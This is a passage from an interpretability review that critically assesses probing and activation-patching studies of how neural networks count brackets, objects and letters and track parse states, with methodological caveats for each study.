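Head A computes the same thing in all three rows, but if we measured only accuracy after deleting it, it would look useless in the first two and essential in the third. In the first row, the model was already wrong, so deleting head A could not lower its accuracy. In the second, head B was enough to produce the correct answer without head A.

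Pythia-6.9b had this kind of redundancy. Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and strengthening either set brought accuracy to about 100%. This shows that each set can produce the right answer when amplified, but it doesn't show how much the unmodified model relies on either set.

The rise from 0% to 100% may also be less dramatic than it looks. For a given number of parentheses, the prompts were identical except for a three-digit number, so a small change in the scores could turn almost every answer from wrong to right. The number of open parentheses also rose with the number of times `str` appeared and with the length of the prompt, so a head could have succeeded by tracking either of those. Prompts with lists, comments and already closed pairs would better test whether the reliable heads count open brackets. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic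 data may exaggerate how well the method works.

### Reading the count where the model doesn't use it

Patching and probing can also locate the count in different parts of a network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two methods in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and processes each as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches and produces the answer. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles in images with one to ten objects, until it was 100% accurate on both training and test images.

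They then took an image with two objects, A and B, and removed B. The network answered "two" for the first image and "one" for the second. Copying the hidden state at B's patch from the first image into the second changed the answer to "two", but only in the early layers, where the state still described what was in the patch.

Copying the state of A in the middle layers changed the answer from "one" to "two", and copying in the other direction changed "two" to "one". This was more surprising, because A is in the same place in both images. Its state must by then have contained something about the rest of the image. However, linear probes could recover the total count only poorly from object patches in these layers.

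| Hidden state | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the state change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patch | Final | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

The object patches had no effect in the final layers partly because the design lets nothing move from the patches to CLS after the last attention layer. The result for CLS in the middle layers is more informative. CLS already contained the count, but later layers were still adding information from the patches, which apparently overrode the copied value.

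The weak probe results in the middle layers need more caution. Huang and Chang generated 1,000 images and trained the probe on one object patch from each of about 750 of them. The hidden state has 768 numbers, so the probe could easily have fitted its training set without learning a general rule. A probe with more data might have found the count. The patches may also have held only a rough version of it. When they copied a single object's state from an image with three or four objects into an image with one, the answer rose to "two" but never to the full number. They found the same general pattern across the 20 pairs of images they tested.

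### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) reported a similar mismatch in language models that count badly. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter appears in a word. The correct answers to the 10,000 questions were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score about 33%, and the models did little better. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1".

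Linear probes did much better, reading the letter's count at the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In one Qwen model, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, but the count was still partly readable. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer internally and then suppress it.

The probes don't quite show that the model counts the letter in the question. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words left out of its training, which rules out memorising whole words. But such a probe could also recover the count from a model that stored each word's spelling and never counted the letter. We could check this by training a probe for the number of p's in "apple" when the prompt asks about l's. If it did equally well, the probe would be reading the spelling and not the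 model's answer. Words with three copies of a letter also tend to be longer than words with one, so some of the accuracy may come from word length.

To study the suppression, Datta and colleagues applied the output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows what the model would have answered at each stage. They measured the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward layer by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward layer widened it by about 7.5 points.

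The gap can widen without the model suppressing the right answer. Suppose the last layer raises the wrong answer's probability from 2% to 60% and the right answer's from 1% to 25%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 35, although the right answer has become 25 times as likely. The researchers also calculated the gap only for questions the model got wrong, so it had to end up above zero.

Patching gave some more direct evidence. When Datta and colleagues copied the states of one late attention head in Qwen from a run with the right context into a run with the wrong one, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 10% to 15% of the difference between the runs. A head that helped with the task should have raised it. Datta and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changes to the model would reduce the errors. Rai and colleagues ran a test of this kind by strengthening the reliable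 components, and weakening the supposedly harmful ones to see whether the models count better would be more convincing than patching alone.

### Editing a parse

Ordinary sentences also have nested structure, but a stack for them is harder to define than a stack of brackets. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) took their definition from a standard parser, which keeps a stack of partly built phrases. At each step, the parser either links the top two phrases, in either direction, or moves on to the next word. Their main probe was a small multilayer network that predicted the parser's next step from GPT-2's hidden states for the main words of the top two phrases.

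The parser, not GPT-2, kept track of the stack in this experiment. The probe's success shows that GPT-2's hidden states contain information about which words belong together, but not that GPT-2 has a stack of its own, since the probe can work without one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) later applied the probe to pairs of words in the smaller Pythia-70m, separately from the parser.

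Eisape and colleagues also built a probe without an explicit stack that used all the earlier words instead. It predicted the individual steps better, but the stack-based probe produced more accurate parses. They took the more accurate parses as support for a stack-like representation in GPT-2, but the explicit stack could equally have made parsing easier for the probe.

They tested causal use with ambiguous sentences. In "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". Replacing "left" with "performed" shifted the probe's output towards the new-clause parse and raised the probability GPT-2 assigned to "went on".

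Eisape and colleagues then used the probes to edit GPT-2's hidden states in favour of one parse or the other, and reported that these edits could steer its predictions for the next words. This result is in one respect more informative than a successful alignment search, because the probes were trained only on parse trees and so were not rewarded for edits that produced the desired words.

An edit could still have changed something that usually accompanies the parse, such as whether the verb takes an object. The test sentences help narrow this down because they include continuations that fit both parses and others that fit neither. An edit that changes only the parse should shift the balance between "went on" and a continuation that treats the party as what the band left, but have little effect on the others.
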